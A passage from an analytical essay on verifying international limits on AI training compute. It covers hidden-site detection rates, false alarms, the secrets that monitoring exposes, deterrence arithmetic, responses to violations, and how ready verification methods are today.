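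| Flags needed for a visit | Hidden sites found, out of 10 | Ordinary sites visited | Years to make every visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.0 | 4,279 | 238 |
| At least two | 9.7 | 218 | 13 |
| All three | 7.3 | 4 | Less than 1 |

Requiring all three flags makes the search practical but misses about a quarter of the hidden sites. Requiring only two catches nearly all of them, but only about one visit in 23 would find a hidden site. Negotiators could accept the three-flag rule or agree to far more than 18 visits.

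Different methods can also raise false alarms at the same sites. Satellite images and electricity records may be independent for hidden sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, but a large hospital has both the cooling equipment and the steady electricity load that these methods look for. If all three methods flagged the same ordinary sites, inspectors would have to visit 1,500 of them under any rule in the table. To avoid that, at least one method should look for something hospitals don't have, such as a purchase of AI chips.

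Lower thresholds produce far more false alarms. Suppose a search for 100-kilowatt sites has to rule out two million ordinary electricity customers. Even with three independent methods and the strictest rule, 250 of those customers would be flagged by mistake, and visiting them all would take 14 years.

Salaries would be a small part of the burden. If each visit took five people a week, the 218 visits in the middle row would need about 24 inspectors for a year. The political burden would be larger, because the verifier would spend 13 years entering factories and hospitals and usually finding nothing, and governments would start to doubt its warnings. Each visit would also let foreign inspectors see something the owner would rather keep private.

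### More checking exposes more secrets

Daley argues in War on the Rocks that verifying an agreement can reveal sensitive information about a country's computing. The example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor any training run above a set amount of computation, without limiting how far either could go. Even to check that, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. This would also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and how its leading companies work.

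Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses an enemy might exploit. Daley also uses Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biological technology, in which the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley places AI computing between the two, because a large cluster is easy to recognise as an industrial plant but may serve customers, spies and the military at the same time.

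Combining methods increases the risk of revealing confidential information. For example, a rival could compare a seemingly harmless monthly report of a data centre's computing time with satellite images, hiring and chip deliveries to work out when a company will finish its next model. AI makes such comparisons easier, and a rival can store today's reports and analyse them with better systems later. Daley argues that an improvement in one part of verification can therefore worsen another.

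Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored country could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers this approach unproven against a determined state.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting purpose-built monitoring hardware inside data centres. It also proposes a separate facility, checked by both sides, where computers would test the records without revealing them. The computers might report only whether the work broke the rules. This would protect a company's models, but inspections and satellite images would still reveal information about the site.

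Negotiators can also choose a rule that needs less information. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of chips a country owns would not require anyone to know what the chips are doing. The verifier would check only that the declarations of ownership were complete. Data centre locations are sensitive, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

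However, such a simple rule may be too weak. Cankaya doubts that verifying only aggregate figures, such as a model's total FLOP or the share of chips used for training, would be enough. Stronger rules need closer inspection, which states are less likely to accept.

Daley also expects a country to refuse monitoring if it believes its lead will last, since sharing information would give away some of that lead. President Trump reasoned similarly after his September summit with President Xi. He put the American lead at a year or more and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

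### Designing for the worst case

How much checking an agreement needs depends on which failures it has to prevent. Panda and McKeon, who work on nuclear weapons policy, accept that governments can't ignore extreme dangers, but they warn verification researchers against designing everything around the worst case.

They also say that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use, and tries to detect in time any diversion of enough material for a weapon. Arms-control verification checks whether states are keeping an agreement with each other, and its methods depend on the agreement. INF Treaty inspectors watched factory gates, while the nuclear test ban relies on a network of remote sensors.

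In 1988, the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. Applied to AI training, this standard suggests that a verifier could miss a 32-chip run if the resulting model gave its owner no important advantage, but would need to detect a 100,000-chip cluster.

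Researchers on AI verification often assume an uncooperative partner. Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions, including that training spread over many sites will lose little efficiency and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing needed. They argue that a design that works under these conditions will also work under easier ones. This justifies testing equipment against the worst case, but it is a weak reason for a treaty to require all of that equipment. The extra equipment takes longer to build and exposes more secrets, so governments might reject an agreement that would have caught the violations that mattered most.

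With AI, the difficulty is deciding what counts as significant. Analysts can estimate what a hundred extra warheads would change, but they know much less about what a secret model would let its owner do, particularly as the computing needed to train it falls each year.

### What happens after a finding

Detection deters an evader only if something follows from it. Suppose a violation brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if the verifier discovers it in time. With a detection chance p, cheating doesn't pay if

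L > G × (1 − p) ÷ p.

With the three independent methods from the earlier example, the chance of detection p is 94%, and the loss needs to be only 6% of the gain. If the methods fail together, p falls to 70% and the loss has to be 43% of the gain. For a small distributed run with a 5% chance of detection, the loss would have to be 19 times the gain.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation for others to specify. Baker and colleagues go further, with five steps for cases in which the evidence is unclear:

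1. Ask the suspected party to explain.
2. Investigate the particular site, company or employees more closely.
3. Use methods that would normally be too intrusive, such as letting more people read the code.
4. Demand that some or all of the party's declared clusters stop while the investigation continues.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that nobody can profit from a series of ambiguous violations.

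Pausing the declared clusters in the fourth step would end any violation there, but training at a hidden site would continue. The investigators in the haulage example would therefore gain more from a quick visit to the warehouse than from shutting down the declared clusters.

If the evidence is clear, other parties could impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw security guarantees or stop complying themselves. Baker and colleagues also list cyberattacks and military strikes. All of these responses would harm both sides, so they work best as threats. If the other parties stopped complying, the race that the agreement was meant to prevent would resume.

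Someone also has to decide whether a company that broke the limits acted without its government's involvement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations on their territory or equipment. If a government reports a secret cluster before foreign inspectors find it, its denial of involvement would be more believable than if it had said nothing.

Daley wants the parties to agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what will follow from it, so that they don't argue about the rules in the middle of a crisis. The nuclear model is of limited help because the IAEA reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

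The United States and China don't yet have a working channel even for much simpler messages, such as reports of AI incidents. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for these reports in September, but it was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials relied mostly on direct contact. If either government found a suspicious data centre in the other country today, it would have no agreed procedure for raising it.

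### Whether verification is good enough now

The most optimistic view is that governments could start verifying limits immediately. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work beside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It claims that these inspectors could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as an unauthorised take-off from an airport. The comparison is reasonable for companies and data centres that inspectors can enter, but inspections don't help with data centres that nobody has reported.

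The MIRI drafters believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if it began today, though they say advances in AI could undermine it and the political will is missing. Koopmanschap and Barten share that confidence about declared sites and new chips, but not about clusters that someone is trying to hide.

Others consider the technical methods unready. Baker and colleagues expect some early assurance from the layers that rely on people, but think the three technical layers still need substantial research. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, advises the US government to speed up the development of verification technology so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. Its main authors, from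 the think tank Institute for Progress, are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm.

Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. A government that wants to stop known companies from training larger models can use inspectors and power switches. If it wants to let them keep running their chips while proving that they aren't training a forbidden model, it needs equipment that exists only in pilots. If it wants proof that a rival state has no secret cluster, even five years of work on better equipment for declared data centres won't provide it.
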